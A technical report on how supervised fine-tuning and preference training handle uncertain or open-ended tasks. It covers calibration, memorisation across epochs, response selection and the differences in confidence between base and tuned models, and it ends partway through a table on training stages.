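# Task uncertainty in the alignment of instruction-tuned language models

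## What makes a task uncertain, and how instruction tuning works

An instruction-tuned language model is a text-predicting model that developers have trained further to follow requests, such as answering questions, writing code or drafting letters. This training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the pretrained model to reproduce example responses to instructions. In preference training, they train it using judgements of which of two responses is better. Both stages are part of alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend. Task uncertainty is the extent to which a request leaves open what would count as a good response, regardless of how much knowledge the model has.

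The question "What is 48 plus 36?" has one right answer, 84, while "What are the best ways to handle a breakup?" has many good ones. In *Uncertainty Aware Learning for Language Model Alignment*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) put the breakup question to two differently tuned versions of the same small model. The answers differed, but both were sensible. One included avoiding rebound relationships and getting rid of photos and gifts, while the other included taking breaks from social media and forgiving the ex.

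A typical training set represents the two requests in the same way. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper that documents an open training recipe, describes SFT as next-token training on a collection of prompt and response pairs. The training set pairs the sum with "84" and the breakup with one list of advice, but it doesn't record that many other lists would have been just as good.

### Five things that go by the name of uncertainty

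A task can be uncertain because it has many valid answers. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, give the example "Give me an example of an animal that lives in the desert." Someone who knows a desert animal can name it with full confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, so it tends to divide its probability among answers such as camel, scorpion and fennec fox, and repeated sampling gives different answers. This spread doesn't mean that the model lacks knowledge. Goloburda and colleagues cite an earlier finding that as the number of valid answers grows, the top answer's probability falls while the total over all valid answers stays about the same.

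A task can be uncertain because the request is unclear. One prompt in a real dataset reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows two responses to it. In one, the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displays a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings, and asking the user which one they meant would resolve the uncertainty, whereas the desert animal example needs no clarification.

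Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement between judges in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had compared each pair of responses. Even after leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found judges on opposite sides in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. For example, judges split over length when one response to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" had 356 words and the other had 53. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements the team classified in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. An underspecified prompt played a part in 20% and 22%, and mistakes in the responses, which one judge may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%.

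A wrong or noisy label does not make a task uncertain. If a dataset gives 74 as the answer to 48 plus 36, someone made a mistake, and the sum still has one correct answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, which better procedures can mostly fix. It treats disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience as signal worth recording. Telling the two apart takes extra work. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), a dataset of judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers collected an explanation with every label and then ran a round of validation to find the mistaken labels.

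A task can be uncertain because the model does not know the answer. "In what year did this village get its first railway station?" has one right answer once the village is named, but a model that never learned the fact can only guess. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarifying the question had little effect when knowledge was missing. Looking the fact up helps, as does declining to answer.

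Uncertainty comes from the task when a request is unclear or has many valid answers. It comes from the model when the model lacks knowledge, which this report calls model uncertainty, and from the dataset when a label is wrong. Disagreement among judges is a symptom, and someone has to look at the case to find the cause. Evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the cause is usually taste or an unclear prompt, so disagreement is mostly a sign of task uncertainty.

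Some questions are hard to classify. *Rethinking the Uncertainty* (Beigi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" among the questions that models may answer with unwarranted confidence. This question will have a single right answer, but no model or person can know it today. A good response explains why.

Textbooks divide uncertainty more coarsely, into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no further information can remove, as in the toss of a fair coin, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Goloburda and colleagues argue that language tasks do not fit this division well. The variety of desert animals is real diversity of meaning, so "irreducible noise" describes it poorly. The user can reduce the uncertainty in an unclear request, but more training cannot. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*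 (2026) keeps ambiguity and missing knowledge, but its third component is the randomness of sampling from the model. This randomness comes from neither the request nor the model's knowledge, and developers can change it by adjusting a setting.

Confusing the kinds of uncertainty makes it measurably harder to pick out the answers to reject. Goloburda and colleagues built 539 question triplets from common source material, each with a version that has one right answer, a "name one of" version, and a version with key context removed. They then tested 16 ways of scoring a model's confidence on five models. They rated each method by how well its scores picked out the answers to reject, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect ordering. Asking the models to state their confidence scored 0.611 on the questions with one right answer and 0.262 on the "name one of" questions. Every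 other method also scored lower on the "name one of" questions.

### From instructions to a tuned model

The first step is to collect instructions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes in detail how the Allen Institute for AI trained its open models. For the everyday chat version, the team gathered prompts from many sources and filtered out material such as requests for images the model cannot make and examples with excessive repetition. The final SFT mix held about 2.15 million prompts, some 302,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations.

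Next, each instruction needs a response, which a person may write or a stronger model may generate. Developers can also sample several candidates and choose among them. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the usual procedure, rejection sampling, in which developers generate several responses, rank them, fine-tune on the top one or few, and discard the rest. For parts of the SFT data behind two of the models in *OLMo-Detect*, the developers took a majority vote over five completions. Voting removes errors in arithmetic, but when a request is open-ended, discarding candidates removes good answers along with bad ones, and the remaining training example doesn't show how many good answers there were.

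Some prompts do get more than one response. For the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, the team kept up to 16 completions for many mathematics, science and programming prompts. For one large set of programming prompts, it generated up to 16 solutions each and filtered them with test cases. So the repeated prompts are mostly ones with a checkable result that can be reached in many ways. The team did not repeat the chat prompts in this way, though their results themselves could differ.

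Fine-tuning then trains the model to predict every stored response token by token. The standard supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss has no term for how open-ended the request was.

The developers then collect comparisons. Here one public dataset shows each point of loss unusually clearly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, had three to five people rate each pair of responses from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). The team then

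- removed any pair that at least one person had marked as having no valid response;
- kept only the three ratings that agreed most with each other;
- excluded the pair if even those three differed by more than 2, since the task might be "overly subjective" or the annotators might have missed something;
- averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number;
- left pairs that came out at 0, a tie, out of reward model training.

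Suppose five people give −3, −2, +1, +2 and +2. The three closest ratings average 1.67, which rounds to +2, so the pair is recorded as "response 2 is better". The record omits the ratings of the two people who clearly preferred response 1. If three people instead give +1, +1 and −1, the average rounds to 0 and the pair drops out of training.

These steps are reasonable because some ratings are careless, but they also raise the apparent agreement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) of 0.878 for the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference data after similar filtering. Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 when they included all HelpSteer2 annotations. The two figures come from different rating tasks, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

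Close calls between responses become more common as models improve. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of comparisons rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply over successive batches, because annotators had to choose between two equally good responses. One solution is to build pairs that are easy to judge. The *Olmo 3* team included candidates from weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one. The average over nine benchmarks rose from 55.4 to 57.4, but AlpacaEval 2, the one that tests open-ended chat, fell from 47.5 to 47.0. Strong contrast between responses seems to have helped mainly on tasks with checkable answers.

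A rejected response can also be a good one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes reusing candidates that rejection sampling did not select as "rejected" examples in preference data for images and text. For a question about a breakup, good advice could become an example of what to avoid.

In preference training, developers may train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, and then train the language model to earn high scores. They may instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Where several people judged a pair, Zhang and colleagues describe the majority vote as standard, so a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label. For tasks with checkable answers, developers often add a stage of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule tests the answer, so taste hardly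 matters.

### Entropy, perplexity, calibration and coverage

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

with the sum running over all outcomes. If one outcome is certain, H is 0. Four desert animals at 25% each give 2 bits. One animal at 97% and three at 1% give about 0.24 bits.

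Entropy over wordings can overstate a model's uncertainty about an answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) gives the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", which are the same answer. If a model splits its probability between only these two sentences, it has some entropy over sentences but none over meanings. Some methods therefore group sampled answers by meaning before measuring the spread.

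The perplexity of a particular text is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average is 2 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity alone can't distinguish an unusual but excellent piece of breakup advice from a wrong sum, because both can have high perplexity.

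Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, about four in five are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To estimate it, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Here is an invented case with 100 answers:

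| Answers in bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.12. Most of it comes from the last bin, where the model is overconfident.

ECE requires answers that can be marked right or wrong. Coverage measures how much of the range of valid answers a model produces when sampled repeatedly. Suppose a list contains twelve acceptable desert animals and a model, asked 100 times, says "camel" every time with near-total confidence. Its calibration is excellent because it is always right, but its coverage is only one in twelve. The same model might also be well calibrated on thousands of factual questions and still give its users the same animal, the same joke and the same breakup advice. Discussing methods that treat varied samples as a sign of a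 poor answer, Yang and colleagues make the related point that a model with only one response to "Tell me a joke" would be unfit for many of the things people use these models for.

### The claim about equal treatment

In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues object that existing alignment methods overlook tasks' intrinsic uncertainty, "learning all data samples equally". In one of their two example conversations, a user asks whether theory or experiment shows that the wavefunctions of atoms and molecules must fall off exponentially with distance, and the reply derives the result. In the other, a novelist wants to turn a hero into a villain, and the reply offers thoughts on what makes a good antagonist. Standard SFT applies the same level of supervision to both. Wang and colleagues propose training the model to follow the stored response strictly when the example is certain and more loosely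 when it is uncertain. Their method, uncertainty-aware learning (UAL), does this by varying the amount of label smoothing per example.

The claim is a fair description of the standard SFT loss, but it fits the whole pipeline less well, because developers already treat uncertain examples differently when they filter out divisive comparisons and drop ties. Wang and colleagues are cautious about whether equal treatment does harm, saying only that it "may" lead to worse performance and less efficient use of data. They also acknowledge that their concept of uncertainty rests largely on empirical insight, without much theory behind it. They give each example a single score, but the kinds of uncertainty behind that score can require different treatment. A looser target may suit the novelist's question, while an unclear request needs a stored response that asks what the user meant, and a wrong sum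 needs correcting.

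## What the fine-tuning loss does with an uncertain target

The SFT loss scores a model one token at a time. At each position in a stored response, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the stored token. For a prompt x and a stored response of T tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. The logarithms in this section are natural ones.

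In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) write the same loss as a cross-entropy, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another. For a target Q and model prediction p, the cross-entropy at one position is −Σ Q_k log p_k, where k runs over the vocabulary. Standard SFT uses a one-hot target, so Q is 1 for the stored token and 0 for every other token, leaving only the stored token's term in the sum.

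### How hard each token pulls

A model computes its probabilities from a raw score, or logit, for each token. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of token k is p_k − Q_k, and training moves each logit in the direction opposite its gradient. Suppose a user asks for a desert animal and the model gives "camel" 0.5, "scorpion" 0.3 and "fox" 0.2, treating each as a single token. If the stored answer is "scorpion", the gradients are +0.5 for camel, −0.7 for scorpion and +0.2 for fox. The update raises the logit for scorpion and lowers the logits for camel and fox, which are also valid answers. Another example with "camel" as the stored answer would partly reverse this update.

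Standard SFT gives every token the same weight, but some tokens change the model far more than others. The gradient on the stored token's logit has a size of 0.01 if the model already gives that token a probability of 0.99, and 0.95 if the model gives it 0.05. The gradients from a hundred tokens of the first kind therefore add up to about the same size as the gradient from one token of the second.

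*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) found that, in mathematical solutions, models predict fixed conjunctions, structural tokens and specific vocabulary with much higher confidence than average. Most of the gradient therefore comes from positions where the text was hard to predict. A low probability on the stored token can mean that the response could reasonably have gone another way or that the model lacks knowledge (Xie et al.), and the gradient is the same in both cases.

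### Whether one-hot targets teach certainty

Critics of one-hot targets argue that they teach a model to be certain, which is correct for a single example, since the loss is lowest when the stored token has a probability of 1. Xie and colleagues write that forcing a model to imitate every token can induce overconfidence. Chen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss for mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few patterns of response. But training minimises the average loss over many examples, and that average can be lowest when the model gives the stored tokens probabilities below 1.

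In an invented set of 100 similar prompts asking how to handle a breakup, 70 of the stored responses are lists (form A) and 30 are paragraphs (form B). If the model cannot distinguish the prompts, it has to give form A the same probability p every time. The average loss is then −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), and the average gradient on A's logit is p − 0.7.

| Probability of form A | Average loss | Average gradient on A's logit |
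|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | +0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | +0.29 |

Although every target in the set is one-hot, the model learns the proportion of list examples and settles at a probability of 0.7 for A. At that probability, each of the 70 list examples pushes A's logit up by 0.3 and each of the 30 paragraph examples pushes it down by 0.7, so the pushes total 21 in each direction and cancel.

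This works because log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that this may not be obvious, because the loss on each instance depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred. In its example, two classes occur 80% and 20% of the time, and predicting exactly those probabilities gives the lowest expected loss.

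*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through a case where the true probability is 0.7 and reaches the same result. It also notes that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. In the breakup example, a model that always chose a list would match 70 of the 100 stored forms, while a model that chose lists 70% of the time would match 58 on average. Rewarding only matches would favour the first model. Log loss would favour the second, because a forecast of 0.99 that turns out wrong incurs a loss of 4.6.

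The result holds for whole responses as well as single tokens. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses add up to the response's log loss. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) uses similar reasoning to apply other proper scores token by token.

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, describe the average one-hot loss as an approximation. With enough samples, it approaches the divergence between the true distribution and the model's, plus a constant, the entropy of the true distribution, which is 0.611 in the breakup example. A model that can't distinguish the prompts can't get below 0.611, so a training loss below that figure shows that the model has learned something about individual prompts.

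### When real models reach the minimum

Real models can't represent every possible distribution, which can prevent them from being calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. The S-shaped curve can't follow these steps, so its probabilities are wrong even when it is fitted to minimise log loss.

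Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no remapping of its outputs would lower its expected loss. If a model assigned a probability of 0.9 for every breakup prompt, replacing 0.9 with 0.7 would cut the loss from 0.765 to 0.611. A large network could probably learn such a simple correction, so they expect training to have made it already. But the condition applies to loss on new data. They suggest that older image classifiers were poorly calibrated because developers trained them to fit small datasets perfectly, so a low training loss did not ensure a low loss on new images. A single pass over a massive dataset keeps the two losses close.

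Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to language models by grouping sampled answers by meaning. They predict that a model trained with log loss, in pretraining or SFT, will be calibrated on questions like those in training if it can estimate the distribution of its own answers. They see no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or DPO, although their theory doesn't rule it out.

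In more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions, with 50 samples per question, nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was well below 100%.

The most useful comparison for SFT covers three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained and SFT-only versions were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one model family, and its questions have one right answer, so it tests model uncertainty more than task uncertainty. Even so, it is direct evidence that one-hot targets do not have to produce overconfidence.

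Huang and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning several models on general instruction data made their calibration worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They treat the exam as coming from a different distribution than the training data. If so, the finding is compatible with the theory, which predicts calibration only on prompts like those in training. It is still a practical problem, because users ask things the training set didn't cover.

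*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how well confidence ranks good outputs above bad ones, before and after SFT, across 216 combinations of task, model and confidence measure. The ranking worsened in 112 and improved in 104. A ranking measure can't show directly whether SFT makes models overconfident overall. The length of training mattered. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, the score fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass over the data to the next.

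### One response per prompt, seen many times

The model settles at a probability of 0.7 only if it cannot distinguish the prompts. But real breakup prompts differ (one mentions a cancelled wedding, another a shared lease), and each usually comes with one stored response. A large model can memorise that the wedding prompt goes with a list and the lease prompt with a paragraph. It can then give the stored form a probability of 1.0 for each prompt, which reduces its training loss to zero. Because no prompt appears with both forms, nothing in the data contradicts these probabilities.

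On a new prompt, this model's choice of form depends only on accidental similarities to its training prompts. Suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to a list on 70% of new prompts and 0.99 to a paragraph on the rest, with no connection to what a person would have written. Its preferred form matches the person's choice 58% of the time, at 99% confidence, and its average loss is 1.94 instead of 0.61. Over many prompts its output still looks like a 70/30 mix, but a user who asks the same question ten times will usually get the same form ten times. Counting forms across a test set would miss this loss of coverage, so researchers would have to sample each prompt repeatedly to find it.

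Small datasets also cause sampling error. If lists make up 70% of good responses, their share in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, compared with 5 points in a sample of 100. A model that fits the sample accurately can therefore learn the wrong proportion.

Repetition makes memorisation easier. The loss is a fair guide to how the model would do on unseen responses only during the first epoch, or pass over the data, when each response is new to the model. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) show from published recipes that repetition is normal in SFT, in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The recipe for Olmo 3 used two epochs, the one for DeepSeek-R1 used two or three, and the one for LIMO, a small reasoning dataset, used 15.

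Kopiczko and colleagues then trained a pretrained Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters on long worked solutions and other reasoning examples. They held the number of updates at 51,200 while using fewer unique examples and repeating each one more often. To measure memorisation, they checked how often the model's top prediction matched the stored token on training examples. Accuracy is the average over two mathematics competitions and a graduate-level science test.

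| Epochs | Unique examples | Match with stored tokens | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |

Memorisation depended mainly on the number of epochs. Two epochs had little effect in these runs, but sixteen were enough for near-perfect memorisation with either 200 or 3,200 examples. A small training set therefore encourages memorisation mostly because developers repeat it more often.

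With more epochs, training loss approached zero, loss on held-out responses rose and the entropy of the model's predictions fell. The memorisation account predicts all three changes, yet benchmark accuracy more than doubled. Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its responses, since the share of attempts that reached an end rose from 24% with one epoch to 89% with 32. Too many epochs reduced the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, which peaked at 29.1% with eight epochs and fell to 12.4% with 128.

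*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of repetition more cleanly by comparing a single fine-tuning run of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems after three and ten epochs. Each problem has one right answer, but the reference solution usually shows only one way to reach it. Accuracy on the test problems was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, but the perplexity of the reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high after ten, and the model was less well calibrated. When the researchers drew three or more samples per problem, the ten-epoch model was less likely to produce at least one correct answer. Sampling more randomly did not close the gap when they selected the best of several answers.

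The loss function was the same at both points, so it can't explain the difference on its own. The learning rate also mattered. At the lowest rate Ruan and colleagues tried, the model still hadn't memorised all the training data after ten epochs.

Both teams drew their main results from tasks with checkable answers, where narrowing does little harm because any valid method counts as correct. For the breakup question, the same narrowing would remove advice that some users need.

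### Keeping only the best response

Selection can narrow the target before training starts. Suppose a developer samples four candidate responses to each breakup prompt from a source that writes lists 70% of the time, then keeps the one that an automatic ranker scores highest. If the ranker always scores lists slightly higher, the developer keeps a paragraph only when all four candidates are paragraphs, which happens 0.8% of the time. The training set is then 99.2% lists, and a model that fits it perfectly gives lists a probability of 0.992. Using more prompts and a single epoch would only make the model reproduce this narrowed distribution more accurately.

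A weaker preference has a smaller effect. If the ranker chooses between two candidates and picks the list in 60% of mixed pairs, the share of lists rises from 70% to about 74%.

Xie and colleagues point out that filtering and rejection sampling change the effective target even when the loss stays the same. They also describe methods that select responses to which the model already assigns high probability. Selecting this way favours typical responses, so it can remove unusual ones that are just as good.

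This narrowing is the purpose of selection when the task is an arithmetic problem, but it does harm when the request is open-ended. The SFT loss cannot reflect that harm because it is computed only on the responses that were kept.

### Response length and averaging

How much an open-ended example counts also depends on how developers average the loss. Suppose a batch contains a two-token answer to a sum and a 398-token answer about a breakup. If developers average over all 400 tokens, every token counts equally, and the breakup answer supplies 99.5% of the terms. If they average within each response first, the two answers count equally, and each token in the answer to the sum has 199 times the weight of a token in the breakup answer.

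Long responses can come from open-ended tasks or from tasks with one right answer. Worked mathematics solutions can run to thousands of tokens, so in a dataset with many of them, averaging the loss over tokens gives most of the weight to tasks with one right answer.

Averaging the loss within each response can also change the proportion that the model learns. Suppose the breakup lists are 300 tokens long, the paragraphs are 100, and the first token decides the form. The first token of a list has a weight of 1/300, and the first token of a paragraph has a weight of 1/100. A model that can't tell the prompts apart then learns to produce a list with probability (70/300) ÷ (70/300 + 30/100), or about 0.44, instead of 0.7, so it produces more paragraphs than lists. Averaging over all the tokens in a large mixed batch mostly avoids this bias. With one response per batch, it gives the same result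 as averaging within each response.

### The form of the claim that survives

One-hot targets do not by themselves teach a model to be certain. Log loss rewards a model for spreading its probability correctly when it sees enough independent responses, and the Mistral comparison suggests that SFT can preserve much of a pretrained model's calibration. But with one response per prompt, repeated over many epochs, the loss does nothing to stop a capable model from becoming certain of an arbitrary choice. Ruan and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, because their two models differed only in the amount of training. Because of selection, a model can also fit its data perfectly and still lack variety.

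The problem therefore comes more from finite data, repetition and selection than from the loss. These conditions are common in practice, so the risk behind Wang and colleagues' 2024 complaint about equal treatment is still real. A softer target may reduce that risk by keeping the model from assigning a probability of 1.0 to the stored response, but it cannot add the good responses missing from the dataset.

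## How tuned models behave on uncertain tasks

Developers often release a pretrained model, or base model, alongside its tuned version, so researchers can ask both the same questions. The two versions differ in everything the developer did in between, including the choice of data, the number of epochs and any preference training, and any of these could cause a change in behaviour. Three teams ran their own training experiments to isolate a cause. They changed the loss, the mix of questions or the side that the targets favoured, but none changed only the treatment of open-ended requests.

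Calibration studies mostly measure model uncertainty, because expected calibration error (ECE) requires answers that can be marked right or wrong. Measuring coverage would require a complete list of good answers, which nobody has for most open-ended requests, so researchers use substitutes such as entropy.

### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. They ran each tuned model with and without its chat template, the markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. They took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that answer and computed expected calibration error (ECE) over all four options instead of only the chosen one.

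| ECE on MMLU | Base | Tuned | Tuned, with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The paper reports that tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, from 68.1% to 71.8%, and ECE by 13.1 points, roughly tripling it. In each family, ECE rose less in the larger model. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome, penalises both wrong answers and misplaced confidence. It worsened from 0.15 to 0.22, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration.

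In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) tested versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The ECE of the answer probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, from an average of 0.05 to 0.13, and the entropy over the answer options fell in all nine. Accuracy rose significantly in four comparisons and fell significantly in one. Mistral's accuracy rose by nearly 12 points on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but its ECE on that benchmark tripled from 0.05 to 0.15.

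The results are less consistent when researchers ask a model to state its confidence. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1 answered 82.2% correctly both before and after tuning. Its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, much closer to its accuracy, and the ECE of that confidence fell from 0.33 to 0.085. This ECE improved in six of the nine comparisons and worsened in three.

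Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence became less calibrated in all six of their pairs. They asked each model about all four options, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the option the model had chosen. The difference matters because a model that assigned 90% confidence to every option would have an ECE of 0.65 on the four-option test, where only one option in four is right. The same model would look well calibrated on its chosen answers alone if 90% of them were right.

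The chat format itself affects how confident tuned models are. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how the team asked for it, when the answer appeared as the model's own. The question and answer were identical in both cases, so this part of the overconfidence cannot reflect how uncertain the task was.

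In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) report a case in which tuning raised confidence but not accuracy. They asked models whether sentences from medical abstracts stated a direct causal claim, a conditional causal claim, a correlation or none of these. The models included two sizes each of Pythia, a base model, and Dolly, which is Pythia with instruction tuning. The maximum entropy over the four options is 1.39, using natural logarithms.

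| Model | Accuracy | Entropy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 7B | 25.1% | 1.32 | 0.13 |
| Dolly 7B | 24.0% | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Pythia 12B | 23.1% | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| Dolly 12B | 21.2% | 0.53 | 0.56 |

All four models scored close to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over four options will be nearly calibrated at chance accuracy, so Pythia's low ECE doesn't indicate skill. But an even spread does show users that the model is uncertain, and tuning removed that signal.

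### How learning a format can sharpen an answer

*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama and Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. It tested them on seven tasks, from common sense and logic to judging whether a comment was toxic. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model. Adding five solved examples to the prompt greatly improved the calibration of the larger base models but made little difference to the tuned ones.

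The examples helped because a base model often doesn't begin its response with an answer letter. He and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. Format uncertainty is about how to respond, for instance with "(A)" or with "Let's think step by step". Answer uncertainty is about which option to choose once the format is settled. If each response has exactly one format, its probability is a product:

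p(response | question) = p(response | question, format) × p(format | question)

Suppose a base model starts its answer with a bracket 20% of the time and, after a bracket, chooses A with probability 0.6. Its probability of answering "(A)" is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. If A is the right answer to 60% of such questions, the model looks badly underconfident, although its choice between the options is calibrated. Solved examples in the prompt can raise the probability of the bracket to nearly 1 without changing the 0.6, so the measured confidence rises to about 0.6.

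Fine-tuning on the stored response "(A)" changes the probabilities of both the format and the answer. The loss is −log 0.2 for the format plus −log 0.6 for the answer, or 1.61 + 0.51. The developer may only want to teach the model to open with a bracket. But once the model always does so, the loss can fall further only if the probability of A rises above 0.6.

To see whether this extra confidence spreads to other tasks, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B on the simple task of finding the option that contains a given word, then tested it on MMLU. The base model got the simple task right about 70% of the time. When the team applied the loss only to the bracket, confidence and ECE on MMLU stayed close to those of the base model given solved examples. When they applied it to the answer letter, or to both, the model became overconfident on MMLU. Those two versions had reached 100% accuracy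 on the simple task, so their certainty was justified only on that task. This fits the theory that log loss produces calibration only on questions like those in training.

DPO produced the same pattern. Training on preference pairs that differed only in format preserved calibration on MMLU and still raised accuracy on the simple task to 96%. Using pairs that differed in the answer letter led to the most severe overconfidence of any version.

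The split is easy to apply when a single bracket marks the format. In a response about a breakup, the same tokens carry both the form and the advice, so a developer can't apply the loss to one without the other. He et al. make a similar point about open-ended questions and describe their training schemes as a proof of concept.

They also measured how much tuning had sharpened Llama-2-Chat 70B on each task. They divided the tuned model's logits by a number, the temperature, chosen to bring its probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. A temperature of 1 would mean no correction was needed. The best value was 3.62 for judging whether a comment was toxic, but only 1.33 for judging whether a film review was positive. Both tasks have two options, so a probability of 0.99 would become 0.78 for toxicity and 0.97 for film reviews. Tuning may sharpen judgements most when people often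 disagree about them, as they do about toxicity, but this can't be the whole explanation, because TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, needed a temperature of 3.05.

### Which training stage raises confidence

He and colleagues also measured confidence on MMLU at each stage of two public training pipelines. One turned Mistral 7B into a chat model called Zephyr through SFT and then DPO. The other, AlpacaFarm, took Llama 7B through SFT and then PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. The table also compares the entropy of Pythia and Dolly, where lower entropy means higher confidence.

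| Base model | Training stage | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | SFT | No change |
| Mistral 7B | DPO, after SFT | Sharp rise |
| Llama 7B | SFT | Rise |
| Llama 7B | PPO, after SFT | Further rise |
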